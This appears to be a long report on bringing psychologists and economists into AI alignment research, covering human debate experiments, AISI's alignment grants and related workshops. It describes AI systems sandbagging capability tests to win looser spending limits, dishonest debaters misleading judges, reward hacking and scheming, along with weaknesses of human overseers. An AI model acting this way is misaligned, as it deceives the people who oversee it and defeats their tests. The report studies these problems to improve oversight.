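The judge heard nothing about the weather, but may not have needed to. If the first AI had argued that Bali is too hot, the second would have replied that this traveler prefers heat to cold. If the first had then praised Alaska's warm summers, the second would have pointed out that it is January. A skilled debater foresees losing that exchange and argues about the passport instead. When even its best objection fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there would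 be $10^6$, or a million, possible debates, and the judge would need to read only one.

Debate works only if the judge can follow the argument and is willing to change their mind. Training rewards whatever wins, so if a judge keeps accepting a false claim after hearing a good rebuttal, the AI will learn to make that claim. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to help judges above some level of ability reach better answers than they could alone, and to make the errors of weaker judges worse. They called this threshold an intuition, and didn't know whether most people were above it.

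### The meetings at Stanford and the hiring plan

*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, describes two ways of recruiting. OpenAI researchers had helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and the two groups kept meeting regularly. OpenAI also planned to hire social scientists to run the experiments full time.

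Irving and Askell also talked to individual researchers, including Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals. They hoped that researchers could likewise find or train "superjudges" for debates. They borrowed this research question from psychology, though they could have got it from Tetlock's publications without talking to him. The announcement came too early to show whether the meetings led to joint research.

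Some readers thought the invitation was narrower than its title suggested. In an online discussion, *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, one social scientist wrote that the agenda looked much more like cognitive science. Anthropologists and sociologists study how values differ between cultures and arise from social life, but an experiment with one judge and two debaters mostly leaves this out. Irving and Askell had deliberately started with one person's values because they considered even that problem hard, though this left little for anthropologists to do.

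Another reader doubted that the results would carry over to AI systems, which will have different strengths from people and may need a different form of debate. Irving and Askell had raised a similar worry. They thought comparisons, such as a finding that one form of debate works better than another, were more likely to carry over.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own human debates in the second half of 2019, and *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes them in detail. The team took most of its later questions from a book of physics puzzles. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. Two people who understood the physics argued for different answers, and a judge who didn't had to pick the right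 one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

The team first planned a conventional experiment. Online workers would read finished debates, and the team would compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen only the question or a single explanation. The workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but even these judges were unreliable after about an hour. The team then gave up on large comparisons and began looking for ways dishonest debaters won, changing the rules after each discovery.

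Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so a new rule made each round focus on one disputed claim. They then exploited vague wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited them. In response, the team let debaters cross-examine several copies of their opponent who weren't allowed to communicate with each other. If a liar hadn't settled every detail in advance, the copies would give inconsistent answers. This kind of cross-examination is easy with two AI systems, but people had to approximate it by playing in teams.

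The next problem defeated them. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a few errors in it that neither side could locate. *Debate update*, OpenAI's follow-up report, calls this an obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, three of them wrong, and there is time to check ten at random. The chance of finding an error is about

$$1 - 0.997^{10} \approx 3\%$$

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument.

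Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, in 2026 that the discovery came from these human experiments and that the problem still had no good solution. Irving expects it to affect other methods of scalable oversight too. This is the best evidence that experiments with people in the AI's role can teach alignment researchers something important before the relevant AI systems exist.

The project is weaker evidence for recruiting social scientists. According to the alignment podcast AXRP (2021), Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran the experiments and had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. Barnes and colleagues name four main researchers but don't give their disciplines. *Debate update* suggests that one possible next step, learning when to trust a model's generalization, was probably better suited to machine learning experiments or theory than to human experiments. The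 project therefore found a serious problem for others to solve but created little further work for psychologists.

### The New York University debates

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University later got much better results with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They used difficult questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six of the researchers.

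The comparison was with "consultancy," in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is a pessimistic version of ordinary human feedback, where a rater has only the AI's own account to go on. Judges chose when to stop, and their score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who gave the right answer 80% would have to reach about 83% to make up for one more round. The formula rewards honest estimates of confidence and discourages judges from dragging out the debate until they have seen most of the story.

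Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultations, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time when they had no opponent to expose them.

The result is encouraging but not very secure. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and that calculation treats sessions with the same people as independent. The team also added the consultations partway through the study. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultation. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate should become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing, but the differences between the AI and human debates were small enough to be due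 to chance.

Many of the mistakes looked fixable. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A psychologist could test whether a compulsory second round or some training would help. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed important evidence. That may happen less often as AI debaters improve, although dishonest debaters will improve too.

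### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges at New York University had no views about the stories, but people who rate AI answers often have strong views on the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These judges assessed claims about the disease after hearing from one or two AI systems, which cited sources supplied by the researchers.

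Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it slightly lower, at 60%. The danger of a single adviser is clearest when the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges then kept the right answer only 49% of the time. For skeptics, the difference between the two methods could easily have been due to chance.

The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants. It asked about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51% to 49% after a conversation with a single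 adviser. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

| Study and debaters | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

The questions differ too much between studies to compare their results. Within the studies, debate beat a single adviser by about ten points in three of the four rows, which is fairly good evidence for the kind of relative result that Irving and Askell hoped for. None of the groups reached the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted, and an AI trained with a method that leaves judges wrong in four cases out of ten would learn from many wrong judgments.

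Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one, a question on Irving and Askell's list. When they combined the votes of judges who had seen a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy reached 65%. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Extra judges, like extra raters, help only if their mistakes differ. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if a question misleads people, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. Voudouris (2026) warned in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument toward such questions. The experiments so far don't test this properly, because Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed claims to defend. An AI trained against human judges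 for months could look for the claims that people get wrong.

Two of the 17 researchers on Carro's team list neuroscience laboratories among their affiliations, and the study draws heavily on research about group judgment. It also addresses questions from the cognitive science agenda that Irving later helped set for AISI's alignment grants. This looks like the collaboration the 2019 paper called for. However, the 2018 debate proposal already required a human judge, so someone would probably have studied human judges even without the 2019 paper.

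### Zero to two jobs a year

By 2022, students were asking Vael Gates which jobs the call had created. Gates had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants, and had worked with computer scientists at Berkeley. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022) gave Gates's estimate of perhaps zero to two suitable openings a year.

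According to Gates, the job Irving and Askell had described was really for a few leading cognitive scientists who could program, analyze data and follow machine learning research. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would not qualify. The only current opening Gates mentioned was at DeepMind, where Irving had moved. One applicant reported that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research on people.

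Gates therefore advised most social scientists who cared about AI safety to retrain for technical research if they could, or to consider policy, operations, or recruiting and supporting other researchers. Gates also admitted that using people to imitate AI experiments sounded "not fun," because it had little to do with understanding how people work. This makes recruitment harder, a problem that the National Science Foundation's basic-science requirement for security proposals may have reduced in security research.

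The estimate was Gates's own impression, in a post Gates called a "hot take." Evidence about hiring since then is thin. The biography for Voudouris's February 2026 talk calls him "the cognitive scientist" on AISI's alignment team, which suggests that even a government team with a cognitive science agenda employed only one cognitive scientist. That fits Gates's estimate, but AISI isn't an AI company. Testing the estimate properly would mean counting the jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that require experience with human experiments, including data collection jobs without "social scientist" in the title.

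Two things have changed in favor of social scientists. First, universities, rather than AI companies, now produce much of the research, including most of the COVID-19 study and Carro's. Counting company jobs therefore misses psychologists who could do this work on a grant without leaving their departments. Second, AI models have become better at programming. Irving described those of June 2026 as "incredibly good at software engineering," and a psychologist can now get far more help with building an online experiment than Gates could have assumed in 2022. But the psychologist still needs some knowledge of machine learning to choose an experiment that would change how anyone trains a model.

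Gates's advice was sensible for someone who needed a job in 2022. It is less convincing as an argument about what alignment research needs, because the number of openings depends on what employers choose to fund.

### AI systems as judges

A more serious objection is that developers may no longer need many human judges. An AI judge is cheap, doesn't tire and can score millions of answers. Irving believes, but isn't certain, that since OpenAI's o1 the leading companies have trained their reasoning models partly on the models' criticism of their own work. Researchers have also adapted debate to use AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether an AI critic can help a weaker AI judge label answers for training, with no person involved.

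AI judges sometimes do better than people. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70% for the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate than the human judges, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. They would lose this advantage on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which matter most for scalable oversight.

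The main reply is *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving. They argue that people still make judgments at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system and supervising its work. They list five weaknesses in human judgment: bias, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Psychologists and economists have studied most of these for decades.

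Even when an AI does the judging, someone has to define a good answer and check that the AI recognizes one. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used AI judges to decide, among other things, whether a model had cheated to get a high score. Two people labeled a sample of the same material, using the same instructions. They agreed with the AI judges in 211 of 240 comparisons (88%), but in only 48 of 60 when the question was whether an answer cheated. Checking for agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the people and the AI share, such as both trusting a confident tone.

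People can be poor checkers without knowing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but missed defects that produced no visible error because they never ran the tests that would have exposed them. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed many defects as on tasks where they caught most. The study is small, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes large gaps in the evidence on human oversight generally, since most work is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

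The reply shows that alignment still depends on human judgment, but not that the field will employ many people who study that judgment. Irving and Askell had imagined thousands or tens of thousands of people making millions of judgments, with many social scientists needed to improve their quality. Some newer designs need far fewer judgments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal versions of debate in which a computer program does most of the checking and consults a person only a few times. If 1,000 human judgments set the standard for an AI that scores ten million answers, each judgment affects 10,000 scores on average. It would be worth paying a psychologist to get those 1,000 right, but one or two psychologists might be enough.

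Irving's own plans suggest the same. After leaving AISI, Irving cofounded Resolution, a research organization that works on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had bet on building a research field, while Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines" and would spend heavily on automated research. Resolution's first six research areas include philosophy and scalable oversight, where human experiments could fit, but not psychology or cognitive science.

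## The UK AI Security Institute's alignment grants

While Irving was at AISI, the alignment team tried to build a research field mainly through grants. Its Alignment Project, which opened on July 30, 2025, appears to be the largest attempt so far to pay researchers from other disciplines to work on alignment. It began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) when it made its first awards. By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

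### Questions for psychologists and economists

AISI wrote a separate research agenda for each of several disciplines, in terms people in that discipline would recognize. The main problem it posed to cognitive scientists was systematic error in human judgments. AISI asked how to get good training data from raters who know less than the AI they are judging.

One suggestion was to give more weight to confident raters. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, worse than the best rater alone. Weighting by confidence can raise accuracy to 90% if the best rater is also by far the most confident, but it can lower accuracy to 60% if a weaker rater is.

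The developer therefore needs to know whether confident raters are right more often. Weighting by confidence helped in Carro and colleagues' debates, but confidence predicted accuracy poorly in *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people supervising coding agents.

Another question was how long raters should spend on each answer. In an hour, a rater can make 60 one-minute judgments or 12 five-minute ones. Extra time is wasted on comparisons that are obvious or too hard to settle, so the ideal rater would decide both kinds quickly and spend longer on the cases in between. AISI wanted to know whether people judging AI outputs do this.

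The agenda also covered obfuscated arguments, the problem that OpenAI's debate experiments couldn't solve. Theorists had since designed prover-estimator debate, a new form of debate meant to avoid this problem under some conditions. Nobody had tested it, so AISI proposed trying it with human participants.

The economics agenda was mostly about the AI's behavior rather than people's. One problem in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about employers who don't know everything their workers could do. Suppose an employer pays a worker 20% of output, and the worker has a way to produce $100 at a personal cost of $5, for a gain of $15. The worker will choose a different action only if it also gains them at least $15. Output therefore can't fall below $75, and the employer keeps at least $60 whatever the worker's other options are.

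This guarantee assumes that no action can badly hurt the employer. Suppose the worker could instead take a gamble that produces $200 half the time and destroys $10,000 the other half, and the worker wouldn't have to pay for the damage. The gamble earns the worker $20 on average, so the worker takes it. An AI agent with unknown abilities may have options like this. UK AISI asked economists to find the best arrangement for that case, given that tighter restrictions also make the AI less useful.

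The two agendas therefore required different amounts of adjustment from researchers. A theoretical economist could treat the AI as another agent with hidden information and start with pencil and paper. A psychologist had to recruit participants and find suitable AI outputs for them to judge, then choose an experiment whose result would matter to a developer.

### Terms of the grants

AISI offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. Recipients could also get computing power from Amazon Web Services that few psychology departments could afford. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which put the total at up to £5 million.

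The most unusual part of AISI's offer was ongoing research advice. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor," who spent about four weeks helping to improve the proposal. Recipients could continue discussing ideas with an alignment researcher throughout the project. Such advice could help a psychologist choose a question that AI developers care about. NSF's security program offered social scientists occasional meetings with computer scientists, but nothing so sustained.

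UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before," but some of the grant's other rules made participation difficult for them. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients couldn't spend the money on training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. A psychologist could use the grant to hire an engineer but not to take a machine learning course. The recommended project length was six to 24 months, too short for a doctorate. Applicants had six weeks to apply, and AISI wanted projects to start within two weeks of signing the agreement, which is awkward for anyone who must first recruit staff and get ethics approval for an experiment on people.

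AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Unlike NSF's security program, it didn't ask applicants to contribute to their own discipline, so a psychologist could win a grant for work that no psychology journal would want. But the agenda did point to questions of wider interest. For example, AISI suggested that representative democracy is also a case of people supervising someone who may be more capable than they are.

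### From 800 applications to 60 projects

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and announced 60 awards in February 2026. If all of the £27 million was for these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

In the first stage, applicants described the problem in at most 500 words, and the timetable allowed one week to assess everyone. The research sponsors reviewed the quality of these first applications, so a psychologist's chances probably depended on whether an alignment specialist could recognize a good experiment on people. An independent panel assessed the full proposals. One of the project's seven outside advisers, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, was a professor of psychology.

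UK AISI listed economics and cognitive science among the fields of the winning projects, but its announcement didn't say how many projects came from each. Announcements by AISI and the winners' institutions identify the leaders of nine of the 60 projects. Economists lead two of the nine. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern won the grant for the other, which is on trust and misalignment between people and AI (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026).

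None of the nine is led by a psychologist. The closest to the cognitive science agenda is "(Mis)aligned Preferences," which will study what data AI systems need to reflect honest human preferences. Its leader is John Duchi, a professor of statistics and electrical engineering (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Another Stanford project will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI. A two-year grant pays five researchers to study whether AI models can detect when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Two more grants went to researchers at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, for work on making AI more trustworthy (Amii, 2026).

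AISI chose three of these nine projects to show the range of the portfolio, and the other six were publicized by their institutions, so the nine are not a random sample. Behavioral scientists may lead several of the other 51. But the two economist-led projects are so far the clearest cases of grants going to social scientists, and both are theoretical.

### When an AI fails a test on purpose

Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know things the designer doesn't. An auction is the standard example, because the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay. In September 2026, they and Andrew Koh released a first paper from the grant, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which treats both an AI's goals and its abilities as unknown.

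Bergemann and colleagues ask when a designer can still learn something from testing a model that may hide its abilities. They assume that a model can deliberately fail a problem it could solve, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but can't fake an ability it lacks.

Suppose a company lets an AI buy supplies. The right amount to spend, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the AI knows it. The AI wants to spend $b$ dollars too much, so the company sets a limit of $c$ dollars. The AI spends $\theta + b$ when the limit allows and $c$ when it doesn't. If the company's loss is the square of the error, as in the paper's examples, the average loss is

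$$\frac{1}{100}\left[\int_0^{c-b} b^2\,d\theta + \int_{c-b}^{100} (c-\theta)^2\,d\theta\right]$$

which is smallest at $c = 100 - b$. An AI that overspends by $10 should get a limit of $90, and one that overspends by $30 should get a limit of $70.

Now suppose the company tests the AI's ability before choosing the limit. If the more capable AI is the better aligned one, the company sets a limit of $90 for an AI that passes and $70 for one that fails. The capable AI wants the higher limit, so it does its best, and the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If the more capable AI is the one that overspends by $30, the company would like to give it the lower limit, but the AI can then fail on purpose to get the $90 limit. The test is therefore useless, and the company can do no better than set one limit for every AI.

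This matters because AI companies rely partly on test results to decide how much freedom to give a model. On this analysis, the tests work best on models that are both capable and well aligned, which are the models that least need testing.

Some of the other results depend on a difference between AI systems and people. An employer has to pay for a bonus, but a reward in training is just a number, so the designer can make it as large as necessary. Bergemann and colleagues use this to show that a designer could in principle get any desired behavior from a group of AIs by rewarding each one for accurate reports about the others. This works only if the AIs hold distinct beliefs about one another, and nobody knows whether current models do.

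The work is mathematics about deliberately simple cases, and Bergemann and colleagues present it as preparation for more serious empirical work. The assumption that an AI has stable goals and pursues them strategically may not fit a real model well. AISI said the project would also study how an AI adapts to its user's preferences and when designers should make it forget things, but this first paper covers neither topic.

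It is a success as recruitment, though. Two senior economists and a younger colleague wrote a long paper on alignment within seven months of the award. The economics of information security, by contrast, relied heavily on computer scientists who had read economics. The paper's acknowledgements also include Jacob Pfau, a member of AISI's alignment team, so the contact between disciplines seems to have been more than a formality.

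It is less certain how much of this AISI caused. Many economists were turning to AI by 2026, and Koh lists Google DeepMind as well as Columbia as an affiliation. The new work was also close to what Bergemann and Morris had already done, since the economics agenda cited their earlier work and called for extensions of it. That was a sensible way to recruit them, because Myers's study of medical researchers suggests that getting them to do something unfamiliar would have cost far more.

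### The 41 finalists who got nothing

AISI could learn more about its influence by comparing grant recipients with the 41 shortlisted applicants it didn't fund. It requires progress reports and a final evaluation from recipients, but nobody seems to be tracking the unfunded applicants.

All the finalists got help from a research sponsor before the decision, so this comparison would measure only the effect of the money and the support that came with it. To measure the effect of the first four weeks with a sponsor, AISI would have to compare the finalists with the roughly 700 applicants it rejected earlier, who differ from them in many other ways.

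The narrow winners and losers may be hard to identify, because each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, and there may be no single ranking. The donations made after the launch, which totalled £12 million, could help. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, wrote that its money let AISI fund more projects it had already vetted and did not affect how AISI chose them. At the average grant size, the £12 million would pay for about 27 projects. If AISI's records identify these projects, they are the natural group to compare with the 41, because AISI would have rejected them too on its original budget.

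There are enough finalists for a rough answer about the program as a whole. Suppose that three years later, 75% of the 60 winners and 50% of the 41 others are still working on alignment. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But if one finalist in five is a behavioral scientist, there are only 12 winners and eight others to compare, and the same gap would occur by chance at least a quarter of the time. Interviewing all 20 behavioral scientists about what they did next and why would be more useful.

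### The second round

When the winners were announced, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. By August 2026 it had changed its mind. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* tells visitors that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026," though it expects to offer other academic grants. (This does make the 41 a cleaner comparison group, since none of them could win the same grant a few months later.)

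By then, several of the people behind the program had left. Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution expected more of AISI's alignment team to follow. AISI gave no reason for dropping the second round. The departures are an obvious explanation, but the institute's budget or priorities may also have changed. Some first-round projects last two years, so their leaders may lose the researcher advising them.

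Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, soon granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution). The full grant is more than four times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 teams, and it goes to one organization that plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Little of it seems likely to reach behavioral scientists. Resolution invited theorists, empirical researchers, engineers and operations staff to apply. Its research areas don't include psychology, though they do include mechanism design, so an economist like Morris would fit in. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire early-career people who need much mentoring, and even an experienced psychologist would need a lot of help with the technical side. The best openings for behavioral scientists are probably Resolution's small budget for outside research and its general invitation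 to propose areas the founders have missed.

AISI's other grants did not fill the gap. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Grants* described a Challenge Fund that offered up to £200,000 per project and an earlier program on risks to society that had already chosen its 20 projects. The Challenge Fund was mainly for security problems such as misuse of AI, and its notice in Contracts Finder (2025) gave a closing date of August 1, 2025. So although the institute has held a workshop for cognitive scientists, a psychologist who became interested in alignment in the summer of 2026 seems to have had no AISI grant to apply for.

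Security funding was much steadier, with NSF's program and Britain's research institute both lasting more than a decade. One generous round of grants can pay for good papers, but it gives people little reason to build a career in the field. Professors considering a change of subject, and students who might join their projects, will want to know whether another grant will follow the first.

### Behavioral research inside the institute

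AISI also does behavioral research itself. By October 2026, the work it featured included large experiments by its researchers, published in *Science*, on what makes conversational AI persuasive. The findings could help developers protect the human judges in debates, but a government has its own reasons to study persuasion even if no developer uses the findings.

Unlike a grant, the institute can offer a behavioral scientist priority access to leading AI models and more than 100 technical staff to consult. The paper in *Science* suggests that AISI employees can also earn academic credit, which is often hard to do at a company. AISI doesn't report how many of its staff are behavioral scientists.

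Direct hiring reaches fewer people but can keep them for longer. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, the £27 million that AISI gave to 60 teams for up to two years could have employed 27 people for ten years. The grants were the better way to find out which disciplines could contribute, and they brought in economists like Bergemann and Morris, who probably wouldn't leave their universities for a government job. For psychologists, who have more to learn before they can choose a useful experiment, a few long-term jobs might have achieved more. Those jobs would also have been risky, because a psychologist who joined the alignment team in 2025 would have seen several of its senior members leave the next year.

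## Alignment workshops and fellowships for other disciplines

AISI's grants could help only researchers who applied, and a psychologist who has never heard of AI alignment is unlikely to read a call for alignment proposals. Workshops and fellowships can reach such people earlier. Some organizers hold a workshop at another discipline's conference. Others have built a forum that several fields share, or invite a few outsiders to a meeting of alignment researchers. A fellowship pays someone to try alignment research for a few months.

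### Going to cognitive scientists and economists

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's July 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro and described the workshop as "a call to arms." Two of the five organizers, Konstantinos Voudouris and Christopher Summerfield, worked at AISI. The other three worked at universities, two of them in psychology departments.

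The organizers asked what AI systems should be aligned with when people's values differ, change over time and depend on the situation. They also asked how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, and how talking to AI changes people's values. Their last question, what human feedback measures, is probably the easiest for a psychologist to start on.

People's choice between two options can depend on a third that hardly anyone wants. Suppose raters split evenly between a short answer and a long one, and then a second long answer, full of obvious errors, is added. The good long answer looks better beside it and gets 55% of the votes, while the short one gets 35% and the bad one 10%. The usual formula for turning choices into scores assumes that the bad answer takes votes equally from the other two, so it would put the good long answer ahead by $\ln(55/35)$, or about 0.45, even though raters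 had no preference when they saw only the two good answers. Developers sometimes ask raters to rank several answers at once, so this could affect real training data. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades, but Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have rarely looked for them in judgments of open-ended text.

The plan gave 150 of the 240 minutes to six talks and 65 to a panel and small groups. The closing session was to cover AISI funding, though AISI seems to have had no suitable grant open that summer. According to the Cognitive Science Society's *CogSci 2026 Submissions*, the conference would stream everything except workshops and tutorials, so workshop participants had to travel to Brazil.

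Most of the six speakers were cognitive scientists who already worked on AI. One planned to argue that the later stages of training make language models less like people. The workshop didn't need to draw the speakers into the subject, so its value depends on whether people in the audience took it up. Nobody seems to have reported how many people attended or whether there will be a second workshop.

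Economists held their own workshop on July 6, at a conference on economics and computation. SIGecom's *Workshops* (2026) lists "Incentive-Based AI Alignment" as one of ten half-day workshops that day. Its four organizers included Alex Smolin, who leads one of the AISI projects on economics. They invited papers on topics such as contracts for AI systems, monitoring, and incentives in debate. Two of the other nine workshops were also about AI, and economists and computer scientists already publish together at this conference, so the organizers had much less to explain than those in Rio. But they were less likely to meet anyone new to working across the two fields.

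### What a workshop paper is worth

The economics workshop was "non-archival," meaning it didn't publish its papers in permanent proceedings and authors could submit the same work elsewhere. The organizers also welcomed recently published papers. *AI for Mechanism Design and Strategic Decision Making*, a workshop at a 2026 machine learning conference, had a similar policy. Such policies suit a computer scientist with a paper under review at a major conference, who can get extra comments and readers through the workshop and still have the conference paper count toward promotion.

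A psychologist who runs an experiment on raters gains less from a workshop. Hiring committees in psychology mostly want journal articles, partly because they can't check every experiment themselves and rely on the journal's reviewers. The economics workshop took submissions until June 2 and promised decisions by June 9. A week is enough time to judge whether a paper fits the program but hardly enough to find a flaw in an experiment, so a committee has little reason to treat acceptance as a sign of quality. The psychologist still has to publish the study in a journal, where reviewers may not see why the behavior of a chatbot's raters matters.

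The only publication from the cognitive science workshop was its organizers' proposal, *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), which appears in the society's proceedings. The program consisted of talks without papers, so speakers got no publication from it. SOUPS avoided this problem by including refereed papers from its first year.

### A forum for interface researchers

Researchers in human-computer interaction are trying to build a more permanent community. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) use "bidirectional alignment" for the idea that people and AI systems adapt to each other, so researchers should study both. The group's 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, received more than 100 submissions. Its session at CHI filled the room with more than 100 people, and its online discussion channel has over 250 members.

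The group planned a three-hour workshop at CHI in April 2026 for 30 to 50 people, about the size of the Workshop on Security and Human Behavior. The program had two keynotes, one by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, followed by short talks and posters. Participants would also spend 30 minutes drafting papers in teams. That is enough time for an outline at best, but having an outline and co-authors gives people a reason to stay in touch.

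Shen and colleagues also planned to publish the accepted papers in online proceedings, an edited book or a special issue of a journal. The choice matters for recruitment, because a psychology department would probably value a journal issue much more than online proceedings.

The eleven organizers come mostly from computing and interface design, and none of their biographies mentions a psychology degree. Their theme is also much broader than technical alignment and includes how AI affects trust and well-being. These effects may be worth studying, but they often have no bearing on how anyone trains a model. AIBS 2026, the second annual workshop on AI and behavioral science, is similarly broad. One of its organizers is the Stanford economist Matthew Jackson, and its themes include how people perceive AI and use its advice. Such breadth attracts people, but turnout at these events is a poor measure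 of how many will work on alignment.

Shen and colleagues complain that their field's voice has been "notably absent" from alignment workshops at machine learning conferences. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, discussed the same complaint on a statistics blog. According to a paper quoted in the comments under Hullman's post, researchers have spent more than 40 years trying to fit technology to people, and "perhaps we don't need the word 'alignment' at all." *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, makes the broader criticism that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate.

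Hullman thinks interface researchers could help most by questioning the goal of a project, the way a statistician might tell a client to collect different data. Machine learning researchers mostly want help with narrower problems, such as how many answers a rater should compare at once and how to allow for careless clicks. Hullman suspects that psychologists who study perception or decisions know more about these problems than interface researchers do, and that machine learning researchers could probably solve many of them alone. Hullman advises interface researchers to learn machine learning well enough to publish at its conferences.

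A better interface wouldn't fix a capable AI's hidden goal, which one reader said is what alignment researchers mainly worry about. But people will still have to notice when such a system misbehaves, and what they notice depends partly on what the interface shows them. The response at ICLR suggests that machine learning conferences will include this work when someone organizes it. It may have been absent earlier as much because interface researchers didn't submit papers as because anyone ignored them.

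### Meetings of alignment researchers

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a series of Alignment Workshops attended mainly by machine learning researchers. More than 200 people attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) over two days in March. At least five of the 34 listed speakers had trained in a behavioral or social science, including Summerfield, Voudouris and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics.

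Two of their talks illustrate what such people can add. Some AI researchers look for "scheming," in which a model secretly works against its developers. Summerfield compared their methods with those of 1970s researchers who tried to teach apes language, and warned of circular reasoning. A researcher who expects an ape to form sentences may read sentences into its gestures, and one who expects a model to scheme can make the same mistake. Voudouris spoke about debaters who exploit judges' biases. But both speakers already worked at AISI, so the workshop gave them an audience but did not recruit them.

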